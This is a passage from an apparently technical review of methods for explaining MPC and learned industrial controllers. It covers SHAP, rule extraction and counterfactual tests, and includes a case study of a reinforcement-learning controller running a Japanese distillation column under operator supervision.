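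We know from an MPC's equations, though, that its action depends only on the measured state and the forecast. The outdoor temperature two hours ago can affect the heating only through one of these. A cold spell two hours ago may well go with a forecast of more cold, and then PCMCI has found something correlated with the reason rather than the reason itself. The finding might reassure a grower that the heating is behaving as usual, but it doesn't explain the decision.

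### Choosing one reason

The program considers five possible reasons in a fixed order and stops at the first one that the evidence supports:

1. A limit is active, and solving the problem again confirms that it matters.
2. More than 70% of the alternative actions tried would be infeasible.
3. Without the action, the plant would break a limit later.
4. The action saves more than 5% of the cost.
5. More than half of the past conditions linked to the action are present.

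Checking safety first is sensible for an operator in a hurry, but it can hide the answer to the question the operator asked. If a greenhouse needs heat before ten o'clock and electricity is cheap until six, the controller may heat at five because of the price. The program will find the temperature limit first and stop there. A grower who asked why the heating came on at five would learn only that the greenhouse needed heat to stay within its temperature limit.

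In the first step, the program uses a counterfactual re-solve to confirm the suspected limit. It removes the limit and solves the MPC problem again. If the action changes and the new plan crosses the old limit, the limit helped to cause the action. The paper also uses a simpler test, which leaves out the action and checks whether the plant would then break the limit.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose the crop grows so well at 20 °C that the controller would heat the greenhouse even without a lower limit. Turning off the heating would let the temperature fall below 18 °C, so the simpler test would identify the limit as the reason for heating. Removing the limit would leave the heating unchanged, which shows that the limit wasn't the reason. Only the second result is useful to a grower who wants to save energy by lowering the limit.

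OpenAI's GPT-4o is then used to turn this evidence into a few sentences. In a post, *Symbolic constraints, optimisation, and what LLMs miss*, Naagarajan gives one reason for keeping its role this narrow, which is that language models can recite the KKT conditions, but their accuracy drops sharply when they have to use sensor readings, costs and limits to predict which limit a controller will reach next. Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026) likewise find in *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)* that language models routinely produce fluent explanations that don't reflect the real causes.

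The explanations still differ somewhat depending on whether a template or a language model writes them. On 67 greenhouse scenarios, a fixed template with no language model put a correct cause first 71% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o given a few examples. However, 89% of the template's first three causes were correct, compared with only 61% of GPT-4o's. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif conclude that correctness comes from the evidence and not from the language model, but the language model also seems to affect which causes the grower reads about. The procedure still does not verify the finished text.

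### Heating at 05:30

The paper's main example is a greenhouse controller that turns on the heating at 05:30 on a cold morning. LIME's explanation is that the current and outside temperatures are low. This is true, but it would also be true on many mornings when the heating stays off.

According to the new program's explanation, the heating keeps the temperature from falling below the "minimum safety constraint" of 18 °C. The outside temperature is forecast to drop to 5 °C with no sun, and without heating the greenhouse would fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30. Heating usually comes two hours after a drop in the outside temperature, according to the same explanation.

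This is more useful, because a grower can compare the forecast with another one or decide that 17.5 °C is acceptable today. But the word "safety" is wrong. The paper describes 18 °C as the edge of the greenhouse's preferred range and 14 °C as the hard limit, so an unheated greenhouse would still be 3.5 degrees above the hard limit at 10:30. A grower who is thinking of overruling the controller needs to know whether doing so would risk the crop or just make conditions slightly less comfortable for it, and the explanation wrongly suggests a risk to the crop.

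The appendix has a longer version of the example, with the decision moved to 07:45, the greenhouse at 21.9 °C and the heating at 70%. The predicted temperature at 10:30 is 20.2 °C with heating and 17.5 °C without. The explanation correctly separates the comfort range from the safety limit in one sentence, but then gives 18 °C as the hard safety limit. It also describes 07:45 as night, although the greenhouse data run from May to August, when the sun rises well before then.

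Heating before sunrise is also the paper's example of what the program tends to get wrong. The program can give more weight to current sensor readings than to the forecast, and so present a preventive action as a reaction to current conditions. It was meant to correct this same mistake in LIME. The mistake occurred in up to 45% of cases in the greenhouse, 30% in the chemical process and 15% in the building.

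### The scores

The main measure, answer correctness, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how similar an explanation is in meaning to a reference written by people and how much their facts overlap. A score of 0.478 therefore doesn't mean that 47.8% of the explanations were right.

| | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Without the knowledge graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
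| Without PCMCI | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| Without KKT evidence | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| SHAP | 0.304 | 0.206 | 0.308 |

The 53% improvement over LIME that the paper highlights comes from the greenhouse test. The improvement is 75% in the building but only 14% in the chemical process, where the best of the other methods, at 0.378, comes closer to the paper's method than LIME does.

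The ablations, in which the researchers removed one source of evidence at a time, follow the same pattern. Each removal lowered the score by 32 to 37% in the greenhouse and by 35 to 49% in the building. In the chemical process, removing the graph or the KKT evidence lowered the score by less than 4%, and removing PCMCI improved it slightly. The abstract's statement that every source is essential therefore doesn't hold for the chemical process, the only one of the three domains that is clearly safety-critical.

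These scores come from settings that the researchers chose on the greenhouse and reused in the other two domains. They also tried calibrating the multiplier cut-offs for each domain, which takes two or three days. This raised answer correctness, measured on data not used for calibration, to 0.894 in the building and 0.880 in the chemical process. The greenhouse has no calibrated score because its preferred ranges have no multipliers to calibrate.

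A few days of work can more than double the score, which is encouraging. It is also a little alarming, because a wrong cut-off produces no error message, only an equally fluent explanation that names the wrong limit. Even with a good cut-off, the explanation can switch back and forth between a limit and a cost saving when a multiplier is close to the cut-off. This affected 3.8% of time steps. *Evaluating explanations* warns against this kind of instability.

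The program gave incomplete explanations in 14 of 176 scenarios, or 8%. The causes were unreliable multipliers, noisy data on which PCMCI failed, and missing arrows in the graph. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif say that when the program fails, it emphasises the wrong thing but never gets the physics wrong, so it won't tell a grower that opening the vents heats the greenhouse. That is an advantage over an unconstrained chatbot, but an explanation that emphasises the wrong limit can still lead the grower to change the wrong setting.

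### What the raters thought

Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. Naagarajan's post *Our ICML 2026 paper* gives an average of 4.3 for clarity, which doesn't match the paper. In direct comparisons, the raters preferred the program's explanations to LIME's 62 to 68% of the time, depending on the question, and to SHAP's 67 to 71% of the time.

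The raters agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif reply that such disagreement is common in studies of explanations and that preferences between methods are more informative than absolute ratings. Their reply is reasonable for clarity, which is partly a matter of taste, but less convincing for accuracy, which should be a matter of fact.

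The disagreement also casts doubt on answer correctness, since people wrote those references too. Siang and O'Connor have a similar problem and acknowledge that there is no accepted ground truth for their pairings. With an MPC, one could avoid some of this by removing each limit in turn, recording which removals change the action, and scoring explanations against that list. The references would then come from the controller rather than from people's opinions of it.

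The program did worst on faithfulness, the share of an explanation's statements that the current state or the multipliers support. It scored 0.312 in the greenhouse, 0.092 in the chemical process and 0.000 in the building, while a baseline that copies the controller's data into its text scored close to 1 in all three. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif respond that the metric does not measure whether an explanation is correct. If tomorrow's cold is the reason for heating now, a correct explanation will mention cold that no sensor shows yet.

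They are right that this isn't faithfulness in the usual sense of reporting what determined the action. But the score of zero in the building is hard to explain by forecasts alone, because multipliers count as support under the metric and are supposed to be the program's strongest evidence there. Counting the forecast and the optimiser's plan as support too would have settled the question.

As with the earlier system, nobody has yet tested whether the explanations help operators at work. Until someone does, the researchers recommend using the program only to support human decisions. It should be fast enough for a greenhouse, as an explanation took 8.3 seconds on average in one test, most of it spent waiting for the language model.

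### Where the data came from

The greenhouse data again come from a simulated MPC with real weather. The paper describes the other two datasets as real operational data, but their original documentation contradicts this.

The building is a family house in Burnaby, near Vancouver. Makonin, Ellert and colleagues (2016) recorded its meter readings every minute for two years to help researchers study energy use, and described the data in *Electricity, water, and natural gas consumption of a residential house in Canada*. The house had a heat pump, a gas furnace and a thermostat set to a constant 21 °C for heating. They describe no MPC, so if one produced the decisions that the program explained, someone must have simulated it afterwards. The paper that reports the tests gives full details of the MPC only for the greenhouse.

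The chemical process is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that researchers use to compare methods. The data come from *Additional Tennessee Eastman Process Simulation Data for Anomaly Detection Evaluation*, for which Rieth, Amsel and colleagues ran the simulation hundreds of times and introduced faults one or eight hours after the start. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* calls this a "real operational use case" and dates it to May 2012. According to *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), such simulators lack the noise and irregular faults of real plants. Noise is one cause of PCMCI's failures, so the program might do worse in a real plant than in this test.

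Therefore, none of the three tests involved an MPC running a real plant. Siang and O'Connor's method has better evidence on this point, although they didn't measure its effect on operators either.

### What carries over to neural controllers

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* says in its abstract that its way of ranking and checking reasons extends to learning-based control. But the body of the paper says that the program needs access to the optimisation problem and its limits, and it leaves black-box learned controllers, including policies from model-free reinforcement learning, to future work.

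An MPC with a neural predictive model still has much of what the program needs, since one could remove a limit and solve the problem again with the network in place of f, although Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif also list support for neural models as future work. In *Data-Driven Greenhouse Climate Regulation in Lettuce Cultivation*, Arnaud, Calisti and Polydoros (2025) used LSTM and GRU neural networks to predict the climate for a greenhouse MPC, and both versions outperformed a conventional MPC.

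The knowledge graph would be more of a problem because it contains the physics of the greenhouse, while the controller acts on whatever the network has learned. If the network wrongly predicts that opening the vents will warm the air, the controller may open them on a cold morning to warm the greenhouse. A program that accepts only physically plausible reasons would reject the true one and might offer a false but plausible one, such as removing moisture, so the grower would have no reason to suspect the network.

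A trained policy has no limit to remove, but an engineer could still leave out an action in a simulator and see whether the plant would break a limit. An operator would then know whether the action was needed, which may be enough to decide whether to overrule it. The test wouldn't show why the policy chose the action or whether it would choose well next time.

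## Explaining a trained neural policy: compressed air and building climate control

Engineers can't look up limits or costs in a trained policy, but they can still test how it responds to invented states, score its inputs by importance, copy it into readable rules, or change something in a simulator and run it again. Researchers have tried all four methods on controllers for factories and buildings, mostly in simulation.

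### A compressed-air controller

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a neural policy to run the compressors at a toolmaking factory. Three 30-kilowatt compressors feed about 5 cubic metres of storage. Two can vary their speed, and the third is either on or off. The policy receives the air pressure, the current level of each compressor and a forecast of demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds, depending on the version. It outputs a setpoint for each compressor, which a lower-level controller carries out.

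The policy was trained in a simulator based on two weeks of measurements from the factory. Its reward fell when it used electricity, let the pressure rise above a reference value or switched the on–off compressor too often. The pressure has an upper limit of 8 bar, but the controller does not enforce it. Training only discouraged high pressure, so a real system would still need a relief valve.

People write the reward, so they can read it even when they can't read the network. In this case, the published formula has no penalty for low pressure, so a policy that kept every compressor off would get the highest possible reward. The trained policy does keep the pressure up, so the training presumably included something that the formula leaves out. An engineer auditing the controller would want to resolve this discrepancy before looking at the network.

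Bezold and colleagues tested the policy only in simulation, using demand recorded at the factory, and compared it with the installed controller. On one representative day, the policy held a lower average pressure, stayed under 8 bar and used about 4% less energy. One day is very little evidence, and the policy's pressures came from the simulator while the installed controller's came from the factory, so a simulator error of a few per cent could produce or hide a saving of this size. In their conclusion, the researchers call the approach suitable for real-world deployment, although in their introduction they ask for more research before anyone uses it in safety-critical systems.

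The paper gives no role to an operator. If the policy decides every 5 seconds, as its data and forecasts suggest, it is far too fast for advisory mode.

Bezold and colleagues tested the policy by holding the pressure fixed and varying the demand forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. With one compressor, the output rose smoothly with demand. With three, it jumped whenever the policy turned on another compressor, much as it does in ordinary compressor scheduling. Such perturbation tests are easy to understand, but they cover only the states the tester chooses. The fixed pressures ranged from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, so these tests show little about what the policy does when the pressure has dropped too far.

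The researchers also calculated the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input, and averaged it over 800 random states. Pressure mattered most, followed by the forecast for the next 5 seconds. But gradients can miss thresholds. If a compressor starts when the pressure falls below 7.2 bar, the gradient at 7.3 bar may be zero, even though a drop of just over 0.1 bar would start the compressor.

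### How SHAP divides up a decision

SHAP handles larger changes. It compares the output in the present state with the output in a baseline state and divides the difference among the inputs. Imagine a controller that sets the load of one compressor from the pressure and the demand forecast:

| | Normal demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure | 30% | 60% |
| Low pressure | 50% | 100% |

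The pressure is now low and the forecast is high, so the load is 100%. In the baseline state, where both are normal, it would be 30%. SHAP has to divide up the difference of 70 percentage points.

If we start from the baseline and change the pressure first, the load goes from 30% to 50%, so pressure gets 20 points and the forecast gets the remaining 50. If we change the forecast first, the forecast gets 30 points and pressure gets 40. SHAP averages the points from the two orders, which gives pressure 30 and the forecast 40.

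With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs take their present values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always 1/2. The largest version of the compressed-air policy has nine inputs, which gives 512 sets of inputs to evaluate or approximate when computing SHAP values.

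Bezold and colleagues averaged over 1,024 random states instead of using a single baseline. Pressure again ranked highest, usually followed by the nearest forecast. The scores for individual decisions also made physical sense, since high pressure lowered the output and high expected demand raised it. In one of the four versions, though, SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the forecast, while the gradients ranked the forecast higher.

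SHAP scores were computed for the sum of the compressors' setpoints. They can show why the factory is producing so much air, but not why one compressor started instead of another. If the policy moved load between two machines, the sum would stay the same and the scores wouldn't explain the move.

Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP scores for a policy after only five rounds of training. The level of a compressor ranked as the most important input, ahead of pressure. They conclude that SHAP scores are informative only if the policy is already reasonably good. But the half-trained policy may have relied on the wrong input, in which case the scores correctly revealed a fault. If engineers believe the scores only when they look plausible, they can't use them to detect a bad policy.

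### When the scores mislead

To calculate v(S), SHAP needs the policy's output when some inputs are unknown. But a network can't run with inputs missing, so the program has to fill them in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common methods. The conditional method uses only values that fit the known inputs, while the interventional method ignores how the inputs are related. If the inputs are correlated, the two can give very different scores.

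*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with abstract variables that also applies to compressors. Suppose a controller turns a compressor on when the pressure is low and ignores the demand forecast. Pressure is low half the time, the forecast is high half the time, and each of these conditions predicts the other 90% of the time. The compressor is now on, which counts as 1, and its average is 0.5 because it is on half the time. That leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

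Under the conditional method, learning that the forecast is high raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. If the forecast comes first, it gets 0.4 and pressure gets 0.1. If pressure comes first, it gets the whole 0.5. Averaging the two orders gives pressure 0.3 and the forecast 0.2. The controller ignores the forecast, but an engineer who saw these scores might conclude that it anticipates demand.

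The interventional method correctly gives the forecast a score of zero, but it can give different scores for controllers that behave identically. Suppose two gauges measure the same tank and always agree. One controller responds to the first gauge, another to the average of the two, and a third to twice the first gauge minus the second. All three act identically, but if both gauges read one unit above normal, the gauges' scores are 1 and 0 for the first controller, 0.5 and 0.5 for the second, and 2 and −1 for the third.

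These differences matter to an engineer who wants to know what happens if a gauge fails, but they would confuse an operator who wants to know why the compressor started. The interventional method also tests combinations of inputs that the plant never produces, and the network may behave strangely on them because it never trained on them. *ReShap* (2026) warns that masking a policy's inputs can make the scores unreliable for this reason. The random states in the compressed-air study may have this problem, since real demand 5 seconds ahead is usually close to demand 10 seconds ahead.

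Even if the scores for each decision are correct, they can fail to show the effects of feedback. Suppose demand is steady and a constant load of 50% would meet it, but the policy runs the compressor at 80% whenever the pressure is below 7.5 bar and at 20% whenever it is above. The pressure will keep swinging around 7.5 bar. At each step, SHAP correctly attributes the action to the pressure, but the pressure is low or high only because of the policy's earlier actions. An operator could read a correct explanation every 5 seconds and still not learn that the controller was causing the swings. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) makes the related point that scoring a policy this way explains its decisions but not its performance.

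In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Lademann and colleagues report that their trained policy for controlling cooling at a metal-processing plant cut energy costs by 15.7% on a year it hadn't seen in training, compared with 29% during training. SHAP showed that the policy relied mostly on temperatures inside the cooling system and hardly at all on electricity prices or the weather. The finding about prices is useful to anyone who expected the policy to shift cooling to hours when electricity is cheap. The finding about the weather is easy to misread, because hot weather warms the cooling system and so may affect the policy a good deal through the internal temperatures.

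### Replacing the network with rules

Engineers can also extract rules from a network and use them to control the plant. This is close to Rudin's advice to use models that people can read directly. But if the network still controls the plant and the rules only describe the network, they are another post-hoc explanation.

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, started with a building controller that used a neural network to predict a room's temperature and a random search to choose heating and cooling setpoints. The search made the controller erratic. In ten simulations of the same day, it sometimes had more than a 10% chance each of choosing 22 °C and 15 °C at the same moment. To get consistent decisions, they ran the search repeatedly for each of many typical states and kept the most frequent choice. They then fitted a decision tree to the results, which applies a series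 of tests, such as whether the room is below 20 °C, until it reaches a leaf that contains the setpoint.

They tested the trees in a simulated five-zone building in January. Compared with the building's default controller, the tree for Pittsburgh saved 149.6 kilowatt-hours over the month and the tree for Tucson saved 71.8. The best earlier learned controller saved 129.6 in Pittsburgh and 32.5 in Tucson. The paper's headline figure of 68.4% more savings is roughly the average of the 15% improvement in Pittsburgh and the 121% improvement in Tucson. Much of the improvement probably came from removing the randomness, which doesn't require a readable tree.

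The trees have 1,199 and 3,291 nodes, which makes them hard to read, but a program can check every leaf. An and colleagues required the setpoint to be above the room's temperature whenever the room was too cold, and below it whenever the room was too warm. For Tucson, 88 leaves broke the rule for cold rooms, so the researchers changed the setpoints in those leaves to the middle of the comfort range. The corrected trees obey both rules for every possible input. The controller will therefore always call for heat in a cold room, but the room may not warm up if the heater is broken or too weak.

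An and colleagues could only estimate the probability that a comfortable room would stay comfortable. Using sampled states and the network's own temperature predictions, they put it at 94.6% in Pittsburgh and 95.1% in Tucson. These figures cover one 15-minute step, and they argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number of steps. That is true if the one-step failure rate is zero, because a room can't become uncomfortable later without leaving the comfort range at some step, but it is false at a failure rate of 5%. If the steps were independent, a 94.6% chance per step would mean an 80% chance of staying comfortable for an hour.

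*Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis* (Razzano, Brandi and colleagues, 2025) extracts readable decision trees from a neural policy that cools a simulated office building in Turin. Every 30 minutes, the policy uses 25 measurements and forecasts to set the chilled-water temperature, a chiller valve and an outdoor-air damper. The researchers fitted a small tree to each action, which gave 7, 9 and 6 rules respectively. One rule sets the water to 12 °C if the supply air is at 13 °C or above and the east zone is warmer than 24 °C.

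They compared the policy and the rules with two standard control sequences from ASHRAE, an engineering society for heating and cooling:

| Controller | Electricity (kWh) | Comfort violations (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE 2006 | 1,179 | 9.9 |
| ASHRAE Guideline 36 | 1,146 | 14.8 |
| Neural policy | 938 | 0.6 |
| Extracted rules | 967 | 4.1 |

The rules used 3% more electricity than the network and kept the rooms less comfortable, but they clearly beat both standard sequences. However, the comparison covers a single simulated July with perfect weather forecasts. Razzano and colleagues also fitted the trees to the policy's behaviour in the same month, so the rules might do worse in another summer.

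Readable rules let an engineer examine the controller's behavior. Two of the water-temperature rules have the same conditions except for the forecast temperature four hours ahead. If it is above 23 °C, the controller sets the water to 12.5 °C, and otherwise to 11 °C. Using colder water when cooler weather is coming looks backwards, but the forecast may be a proxy for the time of day, since the building needs strong cooling when the system starts up in the morning. An engineer would want to check this before using the same rules elsewhere.

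Another rule, which sets the water to 14 °C, never applied when the rules ran the building. It came from states the network had reached, but the rules made slightly different decisions, so the building never entered those states. Small copying errors can add up in this way because each action affects the state in which the controller makes its next decision.

Sometimes the copy performs much worse than the original policy. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, trained policies to charge and discharge a battery in an office building with solar panels. The best policy scored 568 on recorded data, where the existing control scored 0. A decision tree fitted to the policy scored only 29, losing 95% of the gain. Some of the loss may come from the tree's coarser actions, since it could only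 choose between charging, discharging and doing nothing, while the policy could choose any current between −60 and 60 amperes.

Butt and colleagues chose trees because they consider SHAP too unstable for reinforcement learning, though they don't report testing it. They also retrained the policies without one input at a time. Removing humidity lowered the best policy's score to 32.5, almost as low as removing the electricity price did, which is odd for a battery controller. But retraining produces a new policy, which may have turned out badly for other reasons, so this doesn't show that the original policy relied on humidity.

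### A copy that behaves like the original

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) addresses small errors that add up. The framework fits a simpler copy, or surrogate, to a controller near a chosen state. The surrogate consists of overlapping IF-THEN rules, so a state can count partly as "neutral" and partly as "positive", and its output blends the rules accordingly.

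They first fit the surrogate to the controller's actions near the chosen state. They then add examples from the whole range of states, since the system may move far from where it started. Finally, they simulate the system under the controller and under the surrogate and adjust the surrogate to reduce the difference. With a single state variable x, this last step minimises

(1 − λ) · Σ (u − û)² + λ · Σ (x(t) − x̂(t))²

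Here u is the controller's action and û is the surrogate's, and x(t) and x̂(t) are the system's trajectories under each. The weight λ sets how much the trajectories count.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum that a moving cart keeps upright. The table gives average errors over 50 starting states:

| Surrogate | Error in the action | Error in the angle over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the whole range | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
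| Fitted near the starting state | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| With examples from the whole range added | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| With the simulated movement added | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Near the starting state, the local surrogate matched the controller's actions about twenty times as closely as the surrogate for the whole range, but it reproduced the pendulum's movement slightly less accurately. An explanation can therefore match a controller almost perfectly in the present state and still poorly predict what the controller will do over the next few seconds.

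The pendulum was an easy test because its controller was itself made of fuzzy rules. Yin and colleagues also explained a neural policy that steers a small robot around obstacles. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the estimated effect of each input on the robot's turning. Their method averaged between 0.61 and 0.67 on four maps, a modest improvement over SHAP's 0.54 to 0.59. LIME averaged 0.45 to 0.52. The researchers estimated the effects using a second approximation of the policy, so the correlations don't directly measure faithfulness to the policy.

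The explanation for the robot covers only the size of the difference between the two wheel speeds. It can therefore show that the robot turns sharply because an obstacle is straight ahead, but not why the robot turns left instead of right. An operator would probably ask about the direction first.

### Asking what would happen instead

An operator thinking of overruling a controller may care less about why it acted as it did than about what would happen next. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a system that answers both kinds of question. Language models interpret the question, choose a suitable analysis and explain the result in words. The researchers tested the system on a neural policy that controls two pumps in a simulated process with four connected tanks.

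For "why" questions, TalkToAgent can use a version of SHAP or simulate the gains expected from the policy's actions. The simulation shows, for example, that the policy will correct the level in one tank first and deal with both levels later. The SHAP scores are harder to interpret, because the policy's inputs include both the levels of the two lower tanks and each level's distance from its setpoint. Until a setpoint changes, a level and its distance from the setpoint move together exactly, so the way SHAP divides credit between them is partly arbitrary.

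For "what if" questions, the system simulates an alternative. A user can ask what would happen if pump 1 ran at 2.5 volts for the next few minutes, or if the controller acted more cautiously. TalkToAgent turns "cautiously" into a formula:

new action = last action + α · (policy's action − last action)

With α at 0.3, if the pump is at 2 volts and the policy outputs 4, the cautious version sets it to 2.6. Users can also ask for a completely different controller, such as a simple on–off rule, and a language model writes the program.

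In one example, the level in a tank briefly moved the wrong way after a setpoint change, and the user asked what would happen if the policy had done the opposite. The simulation showed that this would reduce the problem in that tank but worsen it in another, and make control worse overall. An operator could use this answer, which includes the feedback that SHAP leaves out. But the answer is only as reliable as the simulator, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real plant may not have a simulator.

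The main test measured how often TalkToAgent chose the right analysis for a user's question. Across 90 questions, it did so 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples and 96.6% without them. The test didn't measure whether the explanations were correct, which the researchers judged only from selected cases. TalkToAgent was less reliable at writing new controllers. Some programs crashed and others did something the user hadn't asked for, although a second language model that suggested corrections greatly reduced these failures.

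### Checking a policy and supervising it

The best evidence that engineers can audit a learned controller comes from An and colleagues, whose check found 88 faulty leaves, which were then corrected. The compressed-air analyses mostly confirmed what the designers expected. A harder test would be to train a policy with a subtle fault, such as a bad reaction to a stuck pressure gauge, and see whether engineers can find it with the SHAP scores and perturbation tests.

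There is no comparable evidence about operators on shift. Bezold, An, Razzano, Kim and their colleagues report no experiment in which operators used the explanations or rules to supervise a controller. The "user experiments" of Yin and colleagues follow an imaginary engineer, and Butt and colleagues say that evaluation with people is beyond the scope of their work. This is normal for the field. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers related to explainability reported a study with people.

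*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) nevertheless calls explainability a prerequisite for adoption in buildings. It argues that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, so they must be able to understand the controller, overrule it and explain its failures to tenants or regulators. The argument is reasonable, but some of these tasks are closer to auditing than to supervision. A manager who has to explain last week's failure, for example, can ask an engineer to rerun the policy in a simulator.

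A separate experiment is needed to test whether explanations help people intervene at the right moment. Researchers have run such experiments with power-grid and air traffic controllers. Razzano and colleagues' building would be a good place for one because its controller acts only every 30 minutes, so a facility manager would have time to look up which of the 22 rules had applied and decide whether to overrule the controller.

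## A distillation column run by a learned controller: ENEOS Materials in Japan

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators have worked alongside a learned controller since January 2022. It runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a flammable gas that goes into synthetic rubber. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The controller comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems. The performance figures come from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa.

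A distillation column separates substances by their boiling points, which in this case are close together. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa explains that the column was also hard to run because it relies partly on waste heat from other processes, which varies, and because rain and temperature swings disturb it. A boiler supplies the rest of the heat. Operators had to hold the liquid level steady, because fluctuations harm the product, while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam.

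The plant already used PID and MPC widely, but its staff had tried and failed to automate two of the column's valves. Operators therefore adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes until the learned controller took over. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company had looked for a process like this and didn't want to replace conventional control where it worked well. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports the talk.

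### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, and the controller learned in it by trial and error. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked the controller against past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. They also ran it on live data to see whether the product stayed within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

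Past data can't fully answer these questions, because they show how the column responded to the operators' valve moves, not the controller's. If the controller would have opened a valve further than the operators did at 10:00, the level recorded at 10:15 doesn't show what would have happened. Comparing the controller's moves with past data can expose one that looks wrong, but only the simulator or the real column can show its consequences.

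At this stage, the engineers sent the controller back for more training if they found its behaviour difficult to explain or couldn't see a clear energy benefit. They relied on plant data and their own knowledge of the process. Control Global mentions no SHAP scores or language model.

This use of explanation is stricter than most, because behaviour that nobody could explain counted against the controller even if it worked in the simulator. The strictness is justified because a simulator always has errors, and reinforcement learning tends to find and exploit them. If a valve move works in the simulator only because of such an error, someone who knows the real column will struggle to find a physical reason for it. However, engineers may also reject good moves that they don't understand.

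For the next six months, the controller ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system. According to the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, operators judged each proposal from experience, and the controller could propose only values within the equipment's safe range.

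If a proposal came every 15 minutes, as the manual adjustments had, the operators reviewed about 17,500 in six months. The companies don't report how many the operators rejected. The rejections would show how often operators disagreed with the controller, and engineers could have used the simulator to estimate whether the operators were right.

Advisory mode also helped with a circular problem. In the same council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), a plant owner comments that the company can't leave important facilities to AI because nobody has assessed its reliability well enough. But it is hard to assess a controller's reliability without running it on something important. In advisory mode, a plant can build up a record while people still make the decisions. (Two of the project's leaders, Masataka Masutani of ENEOS Materials and Keiichiro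 Kobuchi of Yokogawa, had worked together on the committee that drew up guidelines on this subject.)

In January 2022 the controller moved to supervised mode and began to set the valves itself. Rule-based limits restricted its actions, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed on. Operators could stop it and return to conventional control. The two companies had also planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned.

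### Thirty-five days, then four years

The controller first ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody took over manually, and the column made no off-spec product. ENEOS Materials had set 30 days as the minimum for success, and the run ended only because the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance.

Hasegawa writes that the column had already made on-spec product most of the time under manual control, and that quality during the trial equalled that of average periods of normal operation. The clearest gains were therefore in steam and labour. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over about a year, with outdoor temperatures varying by some 40 °C, the controller used 40% less steam to maintain the column's liquid level than operators had used under manual control. This figure doesn't cover steam used elsewhere in the plant.

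ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By September 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and Sakura reported no problems with the model.

It isn't entirely clear how much of this record one controller produced. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account with interviews from the plant, describes a new and more stable version that began operation in April 2022. Both can be true if the old model would still have worked and the engineers chose to improve it anyway. A new version may behave differently in states that the old one handled well, so the old version's record is only partial evidence about the new one.

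Even four clean years prove less than they seem to. If a controller has the same chance p of failing on each day, it gets through n days without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

as roughly the highest failure rate that fits the record. After 35 days, the controller might still fail as often as once every 12 days. After four years, it might fail once every 16 months. An occasional failure at that rate would hardly matter if it only wasted steam, but it would be unacceptable if it could injure someone. To show that such failures happen less than once a century, the plant would need 300 years without one.

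This limits how well Alex John London's case for demonstrated reliability applies to a chemical plant. A few years of operation can show that a controller saves energy and keeps the product on specification, but protection against rare accidents has to come from separate safety systems, such as the interlocks at Yokkaichi.

### Calls from the control room

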